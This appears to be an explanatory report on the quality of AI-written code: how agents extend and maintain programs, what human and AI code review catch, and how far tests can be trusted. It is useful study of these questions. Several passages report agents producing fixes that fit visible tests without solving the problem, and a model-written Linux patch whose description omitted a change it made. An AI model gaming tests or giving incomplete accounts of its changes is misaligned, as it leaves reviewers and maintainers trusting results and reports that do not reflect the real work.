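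The researchers used four models and four sets of tasks, which gave 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of them, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were small, and the other was based on only 16 tasks. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

In 454 cases, an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and 64% of the time it was the human-written one. Differences in the starting code's complexity and length did not predict which version would succeed. A better predictor was whether the agent-written functions handled bad input differently from the human-written ones. For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent-written one continues with an empty value. Both pass the current tests, and the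 difference matters only when a later feature relies on the error. Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such differences, so this explains only part of the gap.

Some of the gap may also come from how the experiment was done. Programmers wrote the tests for the next task with the human version in mind, so those tests may reject an agent's different but reasonable handling of bad input. The models may also have seen the human version in training, which would make it easier to build on. Because the agents had to keep the existing function names and inputs, the experiment can't show how well they design a whole program. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models.

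### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own designs. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 steps. At each step, an agent receives new requirements and the code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation or any warning of what comes next.

One problem is to write a tool that searches source code. At step 1, the tool searches Python files for exact text or simple text patterns. Step 2 adds JavaScript and C++. At step 3, the tool must recognise the structure of code, so that a pattern like print($X) finds every print command, whatever is inside the brackets. Step 4 adds more selective rules and automatic corrections, and step 5 adds Go, Rust and Java.

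An agent that scattered Python-specific code throughout the tool at step 1 has to rewrite a lot at step 2 and again at step 5, while one that kept the language-specific code in one place can add to it. In one solution, most of the decisions had ended up in a single 117-line function by step 5, with a separate branch for each kind of rule.

Orlanski and colleagues call this kind of decay erosion. They give each function a weight, which is its cyclomatic complexity (roughly one plus the number of places where it branches) multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10.

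Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 25 lines, which gives it a weight of 12 × √25 = 60. It also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 2 and 9 lines, which weigh 6 each and 60 together. The large function has 60 of the total weight of 120, so erosion is 50%. The next feature needs eight more branches and 24 more lines, and the program will behave the same wherever the agent puts them. If the agent adds them to the large function, its complexity rises to 20 and its length to 49 lines, so it weighs 140 and erosion rises to 140/200, or 70%. If the agent puts them in a new function, with one extra line to name it, that function weighs 9 × √25 = 45 and erosion falls to 60/165, or 36%.

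Agents usually choose the first option. In another problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew over eight steps from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which raised its weight about 18-fold. Erosion increased during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. The comparison is loose because each step adds a whole feature, while a commit can change a single line.

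The researchers also measured verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known wasteful patterns. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the test's public leaderboard, includes newer models:

| Model and effort setting | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 47% | 24% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 70% | 35% |
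| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 70% | 23% |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 56% | 16% |
| Human-written projects (average) | – | 34% | 19% |

A step counts as solved only if the program passes every test for that step and all earlier ones, so an early mistake can cause later steps to fail too. By this standard, models have barely improved. GPT 6 Astra solved 32 of the 196 steps, three more than GPT 5.5. But at the highest effort setting, GPT 6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average human-written project, and more effort also reduced erosion considerably. The leaderboard does not yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

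### Does untidy code make the next change harder?

Erosion is a poor predictor of whether the next change will succeed. Orlanski and colleagues found that a program's erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the share of tests passed at the next step and 0.17 with that step's cost. The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Long programs may cost more to extend simply because the agent has to read more code.

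When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. But the share of steps it solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per step rose by 11%. This also suggests that untidiness isn't the main obstacle to later changes, because if it were, the cleaner programs should have been easier to extend. The extra instructions may have distracted the agent from the requirements, though, so the result doesn't prove that tidiness is useless. Current agents can write much tidier code when asked, although for most models the code still got worse from step to step.

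Agents struggle more as these programs grow. They passed the basic tests on 65% of steps at the start of a problem and 36% at the end, and the average cost per step more than doubled. Poor early design may be one reason, but the later steps may also be inherently harder. To separate these effects, researchers could give agents the same late step on a well-designed version of the program, much as Patel and colleagues did with single functions.

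### Agents maintaining existing projects

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had agents update real Python projects. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project, and the agents have to make it pass the tests from a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. They can repeat this up to 20 times. The benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

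The score for each round is positive if the agents' code passes more tests than the old version and negative if it passes fewer. Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 100. If the agents' code passes 90 after one round, they have closed half the gap and score 0.5 for that round. If it passes only 60, they have broken a quarter of what worked and score −0.25. The final score averages all rounds and can give later ones more weight, so that early shortcuts lower the score if they cause problems later.

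Most of the 20 models broke at least one passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and none of the 20 is more recent than early 2026, so today's models probably do better. Chen and colleagues did not give the same tasks to human programmers, so the results don't show whether they would have broken fewer tests.

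Chen and colleagues compared the finished code with what the projects' own programmers had written. Most models followed surface conventions such as naming and line length better than people did, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index based partly on complexity. The agents also changed fewer lines than people did. Chen and colleagues think the programmers used their extra lines to structure the code better. Another explanation is that the programmers' 71 commits included work that the tests didn't require.

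### Projects before and after they adopt AI

Experiments last hours or days, so longer-term evidence has to come from real projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such files, used the same programming languages and had similar recent activity.

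This design is called difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose static analysis warnings rise from 100 to 156 in a project that adopts Cursor, and from 100 to 120 in similar projects that don't. The estimated effect of adopting Cursor is a 30% increase in warnings, because 156/120 = 1.3.

The researchers found the same for warnings. Complexity rose by 42% even after they adjusted for the amount of code. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Neither the number of commits nor the share of duplicated lines changed significantly.

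The design removes the effect of anything that stays constant within a project, such as its subject, and anything that affects all projects equally, such as the time of year. It can't remove the effect of something that changes just as a project adopts Cursor. For example, a team might start using Cursor because it is about to build a large, complicated feature, in which case complexity would have risen anyway. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimate compares Cursor with normal practice at the time, not with programming without AI. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to large companies.

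A second analysis suggests that the added complexity and warnings slowed the projects down, since increases in either led to fewer new lines the following month. This is the closest these data come to showing interest on a debt. But a settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and He and colleagues could not tell how long people kept using it. If some teams used it heavily at first and then less, their output would also have jumped and fallen back, while the complexity stayed in the code.

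The effect may depend on the size of the project. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) analysed 1,091 open-source Python projects and found that code debt, which usually means problems within individual functions, began to build up faster in small and medium-sized ones after generative AI came into use. In large projects, code debt stayed stable, design debt rose, and architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program depend on each other, fell faster than before. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a given date with the trend after it. In its basic form, this method has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

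A fairer comparison would have people and agents make the same changes to the same projects. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to do this with changes that programmers made before 2021, when AI tools were not yet a factor. They will restore each project to its state before a change, have agents make the change instead, and compare how quickly debt builds up over successive releases. The paper is a registered report, published before the researchers have results. One weakness is that agents will start each change from human-written code, so they won't have to deal with their own earlier choices. The models' training data may also include the programmers' original changes.

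### Does anyone still understand the code?

Even well-structured code is hard to change if nobody knows why it works the way it does. People often worry that teams using AI will end up with a lot of code that none of them can explain. Borg and colleagues call a related problem cognitive debt, which builds up as developers leave more of the thinking to AI, and recommend it as a topic for future research.

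Their own trial could not measure this loss because everyone in the second phase, in both groups, was extending a stranger's program with no prior knowledge of the code and nobody to ask. In a company, the person who wrote a function by hand can often explain it a year later, but someone who accepted it from an agent may never have understood it. A trial that brought the original developers back after several months would come closer to measuring the difference.

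The indirect evidence is mixed. An industry report quoted by Garousi and colleagues found that fewer than half of developers consistently check AI-written code, although 96% do not fully trust it. People who don't check code are unlikely to understand it well. But in DX's surveys, developers' ratings of how easily they could understand their code rose slightly. These ratings may not match how well developers could explain or repair the code.

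### Do maintenance costs quadruple by the second year?

None of these studies measured maintenance costs over two years, so none supports the widely repeated claim that AI-written code costs four times as much as usual to maintain by its second year. Borg and colleagues timed a single change, and He and colleagues followed most of their projects for between five months and a year after adoption.

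The claim also doesn't make clear whether the cost of each change quadruples or the total maintenance cost does. A fourfold rise in the cost of each change would be far above the least favourable estimate in Borg and colleagues' trial, which was 33% more time, although that trial used a small, new program. A fourfold rise in the total is easier to imagine, because AI also lets a team produce more software. If each change took 33% longer, the total would quadruple if the team also made three times as many changes. Most of the increase would come from having more software to maintain.

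## What can code review catch?

Reviewers are good at catching faults they can recognise from a few changed lines, but much worse at faults that depend on the rest of the program, including most missing security checks. Their results also depend on what they are looking for. In one experiment, developers found 12% of planted security flaws in an ordinary review and 54% when asked to focus on security.

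### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer usually works from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them. To catch the two invoice defects, the reviewer needs facts that are not in the diff. Noticing the missing ownership check requires knowing that any customer can call the invoice function with any number, and objecting to the six-digit limit requires knowing roughly how many invoices the company issues each year.

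Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, requires a review of every change, which makes it a good place to study what reviewers miss. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security flaw with 374 in which reviewers approved a flaw that came to light later. The two groups contained very different types of flaw:

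| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failing to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Poor coordination between tasks running at the same time | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Incorrect calculation, such as the size of a block of memory | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 | 88% |
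| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 | 95% |

A missing line is often harder to notice than a wrong one because the reviewer has nothing to look at. But reviewers caught nearly all the failures to release a resource, many of which are also missing lines. They probably noticed these because the code that takes the resource is often close by, which reminds them to look for the release. The invoice function has no similar reminder about ownership. Paul and colleagues similarly concluded that reviewers do well when a few lines of context are enough and badly when they need to understand a larger part of the program or run it.

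The shares in the table don't measure how often reviewers succeed overall, because the researchers collected the catches and misses separately. They found the catches by searching the comments on 404,878 reviews for security-related words, and the misses by searching the project's list of fixed security bugs. The search words did not include "validate" or "sanitize", so the study may have overlooked some reviews in which someone caught unchecked input, but this is unlikely to explain why the shares range from 0% to 95%.

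Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which fits the earlier point that a second reviewer with the same knowledge adds little. Reviewers who had done more reviews missed more, perhaps because busier people have less time for each change. Reviewers caught more flaws in longer reviews, but this doesn't show that taking more time helps, since catching a flaw also prolongs the review while the programmer fixes it.

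### Does it help to ask for security?

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a web service. The change contained two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it hashed stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

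The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One received no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems, two of them with a checklist as well:

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
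| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instructions had a very large effect, raising the share of flaws that reviewers found from 12% to 54%, or a little over four times. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The MD5 flaw was easier to find because "MD5" appeared in the code, so anyone who knew it was unsafe could recognise the problem. To find the other flaw, a reviewer had to work out that the logged database command contained a password. Only one person in the ordinary group did, and that person worked at a bank that warned staff about card numbers and similar data in logs.

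The checklists made no significant difference, although both included questions that pointed to the planted flaws. One reason may be that reviewers lacked the knowledge to answer those questions. Among people who focused on security and still missed MD5, lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation. The groups were small, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

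Many reviewers evidently don't think of security until somebody mentions it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on during review, and 9 mentioned security. When they then asked about security directly, 111 developers said they always consider it. Some reviewers also assume that somebody else will check. One participant in the experiment expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with encryption.

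A company could therefore improve its reviews with almost no extra effort by asking for a security review of changes that handle passwords, payments or permissions. The benefit might be smaller than in the experiment, though, because people may suspect there is something to find when researchers make a special request, and reviewers who see the same reminder on every change could soon stop noticing it.

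### Cloudflare's login library

In early 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing a password. Cloudflare says in the documentation that the library was largely written with Claude and that security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the relevant standards. Willison (2025) quotes the library's author as saying the work took a few days and would have taken weeks or months by hand.

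Suppose a customer agrees to let a calendar application read her account. The OAuth server sends her browser back to the calendar's web address with a code, which the calendar exchanges for access. Before sending the code, the server must check that the calendar's developers registered that address. Otherwise, an attacker could put his own address in the request and receive the code.

According to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Cloudflare's library did not check the address before sending the code. It checked the address only when the application exchanged the code, and by then an attacker could already have it. The attack worked only if the victim visited a malicious website and the server automatically approved applications she had approved before, as many servers do.

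The library's author knew the rule and had thought about it a lot while designing the library. He then forgot to make sure the check was in the code, according to the same entry. The reviewers had the standards in front of them and also didn't notice that the check was missing.

The way they reviewed the library may explain this. Comparing each line with the standard can show that the line is correct but can't reveal a rule that no line enforces. To find this flaw, a reviewer would have had to start from the standard and look for the code that enforces each rule at every step where it applies. Even then, a reviewer who searched for the address check would have found one and might have stopped there.

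Cloudflare disclosed a second flaw in the library at the same time. OAuth has a protection called PKCE, in which the application creates a secret at the start and later proves it has that secret, so a stolen authorization code is useless on its own. The library included this check, but an attacker could cause the server to skip it, according to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025). Here the reviewers could see the check, but to catch the flaw they would have needed to ask whether any request could avoid it.

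Both flaws were public by 1 May 2025, within about two months of the library's first appearance, and Cloudflare fixed them in the next version. The case shows that careful, line-by-line review by experts is not enough to rule out basic security mistakes in AI-written code. It doesn't show that Claude made more mistakes than a programmer would have. Heartbleed got through review in much the same way, because the standard had a rule that the code didn't enforce.

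### A Linux patch and the wrong kind of trust

Linux 6.15 includes a patch that a language model wrote entirely, including the description. The patch replaced a custom-built lookup table with the kernel's standard kind. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Sasha Levin, the kernel developer who submitted the patch, reviewed and tested it but wrote none of the code.

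The line that created the old table included the attribute "__read_mostly", which tells the compiler to store the table with other data that the kernel reads often but rarely changes. This can make the program faster. The new line left out the attribute. A reader pointed this out in the comments on the day Corbet's article appeared and added that the kernel already had a version of the new command that would have kept the attribute.

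The consequences were minor because the attribute affects only speed, and another reader argued that removing it might be an improvement. But two experts had approved a patch that changed something its description did not mention.

Unlike the missing address check, this mistake was visible in the diff, because the removed line had the attribute and the added line didn't. To catch it, a reviewer needed to know that the other version of the command existed and to ask whether the author had meant to drop the attribute. Levin missed it too, although he wrote the file that defines these commands and certainly had the technical knowledge.

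In *ReviewGPT*, nevets (2025), the maintainer who accepted the patch, explained that he overlooked the change because he thought Levin had written the code and would have mentioned removing the attribute. In another comment, he said he would have examined the patch more closely if he had known its origin.

The maintainer's reasoning would have been sound if Levin had written the code. Reviewers can't check everything, so they rely on what they know about the author. If a careful colleague doesn't mention an important change, that is evidence that there wasn't one. The evidence is much weaker when a model wrote the code, because the model may have dropped the attribute for no reason. Since the patch carried Levin's name, the model's code benefited from Levin's reputation.

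Although a reviewer can easily say afterwards that he would have looked harder, the reader who spotted the mistake did know that a model had written the patch. He was in a similar position to the reviewers whom Braz and colleagues asked to focus on security, who knew what kind of problem to look for.

Levin was less troubled, pointing out that kernel developers had been submitting patches generated by simpler tools for over a decade. The maintainer replied that those developers almost always name the tool in the description, so reviewers know what they are looking at. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that most developers in the debate that followed also wanted patches to name the AI tools used. They disagreed about which tools had to be named, for example whether a programmer should have to disclose automatic code completion.

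Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, announced that he would no longer accept AI-generated or AI-assisted patches for staging, a part of Linux that contains drivers (programs that control hardware). He makes an exception for security fixes that the contributor has tested on the actual device. Testing gives him evidence that a fix works, so he doesn't have to judge it from the code alone.

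### How projects treat pull requests from agents

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, looked at 7,191 pull requests from agents in popular Python projects and found that 70% had no comments. Someone may still have read them, because a reviewer can approve a good change without comment, and in some cases the person who merged it may have given the agent the task.

Hasan and colleagues then examined the 4,762 uncommented pull requests that the projects had accepted or rejected. About 31% increased the number of code quality warnings and 10% reduced it. Almost 99% left the number of security warnings unchanged. The researchers concluded that none of these measures explains why projects accepted some pull requests and rejected others.

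Their data do show some sign of selection, however. Nearly all of these pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, and projects accepted 95.7% of those. Warnings increased in 29.8% of the accepted ones and 46.6% of the rejected ones. These figures imply that projects were about twice as likely to reject a Codex pull request if it added warnings (about 7% versus 3%), though they still accepted most of the ones that did.

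Reviewers might be stricter when a change concerns security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 675 such pull requests, which agents had submitted by August 2025. Projects had merged 52%, closed 32% without merging and left the rest open. This merge rate is much lower than that of the uncommented Codex pull requests, but the comparison is loose because the two studies cover different projects and Hasan and colleagues excluded pull requests that people had discussed.

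A static analyser found new security warnings in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15%), even though many of these changes were supposed to make the program safer. Projects merged many of the flagged pull requests anyway. When they rejected one, it was often because the work had stalled or lacked tests. But not every warning is a real vulnerability. More than a third concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which are mainly a danger if an attacker can choose the text.

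All these pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how people review agents' work than of the quality of what agents write now. The results also seem to conflict with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews became longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents. This may be because companies review code more thoroughly than open-source projects, where maintainers are often volunteers.

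### The time it takes to read

Reading speed limits how much code even a perfect reviewer can check. For illustration, suppose agents add 500,000 lines to a program in four weeks, and a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour with reasonable care. Reading all of it once would take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks of 40 hours, so the company would need eight people reading code full-time to keep up. If they read twice as fast, it would still need four, and no plausible reading speed would eliminate the problem.

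Some maintainers faced this problem before coding agents existed. According to Corbet, programmers who maintain older versions of Linux look at around 100 patches every day to decide which new fixes to copy into them. In a comment on the same article, a developer named wtarreau recalled going through about 6,000 patches in a weekend, which would have left 29 seconds for each if he didn't sleep. Somebody else had already approved those patches for another version. He said that attention fades after a few hundred, until a reviewer suddenly realises that he has been answering yes or no without thinking.

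The review experiments suggest that a team that can't read everything should give priority to code that handles permissions, passwords and outside input, because a general review is least likely to catch flaws there. The team could also ask agents for smaller changes that affect fewer parts of the program. This would not reduce the total number of lines, but it would make each review more like the ones in which Chromium OS reviewers did well.

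### AI as a reviewer

AI can take over some of the reading. Levin uses several language models to vote on which Linux fixes to copy into older versions, and people make the final decision. Wtarreau built a similar system for HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic. He reports that it agrees with his own choices 98–99% of the time and has cut a day's work to tens of minutes. The agreement rate can't reveal patches that both he and the system misjudge. The system also sorts patches that somebody has already accepted, which is easier than finding a hidden flaw in a new one.

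Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 vibe-coded applications is a better test of whether AI can find flaws by reading code. People eventually confirmed 56% of the candidate flaws from the AI audits. If programmers had received the full list, almost half of their checks would have confirmed nothing.

False alarms became much rarer after another agent tried to trigger each reported flaw, and people confirmed 92% of the remaining reports. Some of the discarded reports may have been real flaws that the agent could not trigger harmlessly. The number of flaws the AI audits missed is less certain, because the outside experts who found no others checked only a tenth of the applications, and experts also miss flaws when they read code.

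These audits covered complete applications. An AI reviewer that receives only a diff has the same difficulty as a human reviewer, although it can read the surrounding code far faster if the company gives it access. Even then, it has to guess that customers may see only their own invoices unless that rule appears somewhere. Writing the rule down where later reviewers will find it would help both people and AI.

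## What can testing catch?

Testing catches a fault only if a test triggers it and a check then detects the wrong result. Many tests fail at one of these steps. When researchers strengthened the tests in a widely used benchmark, about one in five of the agent-written fixes that had passed the old tests failed the new ones.

### Inputs and oracles

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which is the means of judging whether the program's output is right. The oracle is usually an answer somebody worked out in advance, but it can also be another program, a general rule or a person.

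Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a model writes this function:

```python
def price(order):
    if order > 100:
        return order * 0.9
    return order
```

Suppose a model writes a function that should take 10% off orders of at least $100. The function has two tests, which check that a $200 order costs $180 and a $50 order costs $50. Both tests pass, and together they run every line, so a coverage tool reports 100%. But an order of exactly $100 should cost $90, and the function charges $100, because the model wrote "more than" (>) instead of "at least" (>=).

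Neither test uses the input that fails, an order of $100. A third test could use it, but would still pass if its author misread the rule in the same way and expected the answer $100. A programmer who later corrected the function would then see that test fail and might undo the correction.

### How much failure-free testing proves

Even when every expected answer is right, passing tests support only a limited claim about how rarely a program fails. If a program fails at random at a constant rate of *r* failures per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is exp(−*rt*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Solving exp(−*rt*) = 0.05 gives *t* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r* hours.

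Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines can complete in under two weeks. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing, which would take 1,000 machines about 342 years.

Some safety-critical systems must meet the one-in-a-billion standard. That standard prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish such reliability with a practical amount of testing.

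Strictly speaking, a test run is evidence only about the version that ran. If agents change a shop's website every week, each version runs for 168 hours. A week without failures on one machine shows, with 95% confidence, only that the program fails less than once every 56 hours on average. Experience with earlier versions is also evidence when the changes are small, but nobody can say exactly how much weight to give it.

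The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The six-digit invoice function could run for years without failing, but that would not show that it can handle invoice number 1,000,000. The assumption doesn't hold for attackers either, because they choose their inputs. A fault that one request in a trillion triggers by accident will probably never affect an ordinary customer, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

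### Fixes that pass weak tests

Researchers can check how reliable a passing result is by running the same code against better tests. They have often done this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the fix. The agent's patch, or set of changes, counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, including those that programmers added with the original fix.

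In one task, Django has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. A password stored as a number causes a failure unless the code converts it first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so all 25 patches that agents submitted without the conversion passed it.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write extra tests for the 500 tasks, then reran 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the extra ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are much harder, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

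For 53 tasks, some of the new tests at first required details of the original repair that an equally good repair might not share, so Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests. Excluding all 53 tasks would reduce the failures to 1,683, or 15% of the patches. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, caught only 105 of the 11,041 patches, so the measured share of bad patches evidently depends on how thorough the tests are.

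It can also be difficult to tell whether a patch is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, discusses PatchDiff, an audit of 877 passing patches. On newly generated inputs, 260 of the patches behaved differently from the original repair. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference alone doesn't prove the patch wrong, because the original repair may have unintended effects of its own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the original tests can also fail a valid patch that differs from the original repair.

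A person can apply a broader standard than any test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 agent-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, without knowing who wrote each one. They accepted only 68% of the human repairs. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

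Some of these patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, problems that tests of behaviour don't detect. The agents had only one attempt, whereas programmers can usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do considerably better.

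### When a model writes both the code and the tests

An agent often writes the tests for its own code. If it has misunderstood the request, the code and the tests can both reflect the same misunderstanding, as with the $100 order.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on how far to trust generated tests. Two models wrote fixes for 449 tasks, and an automated tool wrote tests for them. Of the fixes that passed these tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed tests the researchers had held back.

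The models then revised their fixes in response to the generated tests. After revision, 22 more fixes from each model passed the visible tests, but the number of passing fixes that failed the withheld tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from code that fitted the visible tests without solving the problem.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks whether generated tests can distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones. A set of tests succeeds on a task if it exposes the original fault, accepts every correct fix and rejects every incorrect one. According to Wu and colleagues, the best set-up exposed the original fault in 59% of the 619 tasks but succeeded fully in only 9%. This standard is harsh because each task has about 133 fixes and misjudging any one of them counts as failure. The benchmark also uses existing tests to label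 fixes as correct or incorrect, so some of its labels are probably wrong.

### A database that passed 282 tests

*Building SQLite with a small swarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a database engine that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote in Rust. They modelled it on SQLite, a widely used database. The engine had about 19,000 lines of code and passed all 282 of its tests, which were also written by AI.

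A commenter pointed out that the engine gave the wrong answer to a one-line SQL query that joined a missing value to the word "hello". SQL represents a missing value as NULL and treats it as unknown, so joining it to text should also give NULL. The engine instead returned the text "NULLhello". If a shop used the engine to join customers' titles and surnames for address labels, a customer with no title could receive a parcel addressed to "NULLSmith".

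Either none of the 282 tests joined a missing value to text, or one did but its expected result was wrong. More tests from the same models would help if the case was never tested, but they might repeat the mistake if the expected result was wrong.

The author had much better oracles available. SQLite has its own official tests, but the author did not run them, reasoning that the new engine would certainly fail. The author could also have sent the same queries to both databases and compared the results. This method, called differential testing, needs no list of expected answers because the older program supplies them.

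The project that moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust did use an independent oracle, a check that did not depend on the agents' own understanding of what Bun should do. Bun's programmers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the agents could run the same tests on the new version, according to an account of the project that Willison quotes. But tests reused from an old program still can't catch the faults they missed before.

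### Do different models make different mistakes?

When no older program exists, a team could have a second model write the tests, or have several models each write the same program and use the most common answer for each input. Both methods work best if the models make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each separately write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

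Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 preliminary tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed, and the other 21 failed at least once.

The 3/*r* rule explains why 200 tests were not enough. Passing all 200 shows, with 95% confidence, only that a program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs. The worst of the 48 programs failed on 1.05% of inputs, so it had about a 12% chance of passing every test.

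Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Much of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the one passing through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. A model that makes this mistake in its code could easily make it again when calculating the expected answers for its tests.

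Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Voting among three versions achieved only 43% of the gain expected if the versions failed independently. For example, if voting among independent versions would raise the share of fully correct programs from 88% to 93%, the actual vote would raise it to about 90%.

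With three versions from the same model, the fraction was only 0.27. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so it is a poor substitute for using different models. No combination beat the best single model.

Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On one problem, many programs repeated a step many times when a single calculation would have given the answer. They were correct on small inputs but ran out of time on large ones. All of them would have passed a test with a small input and no time limit.

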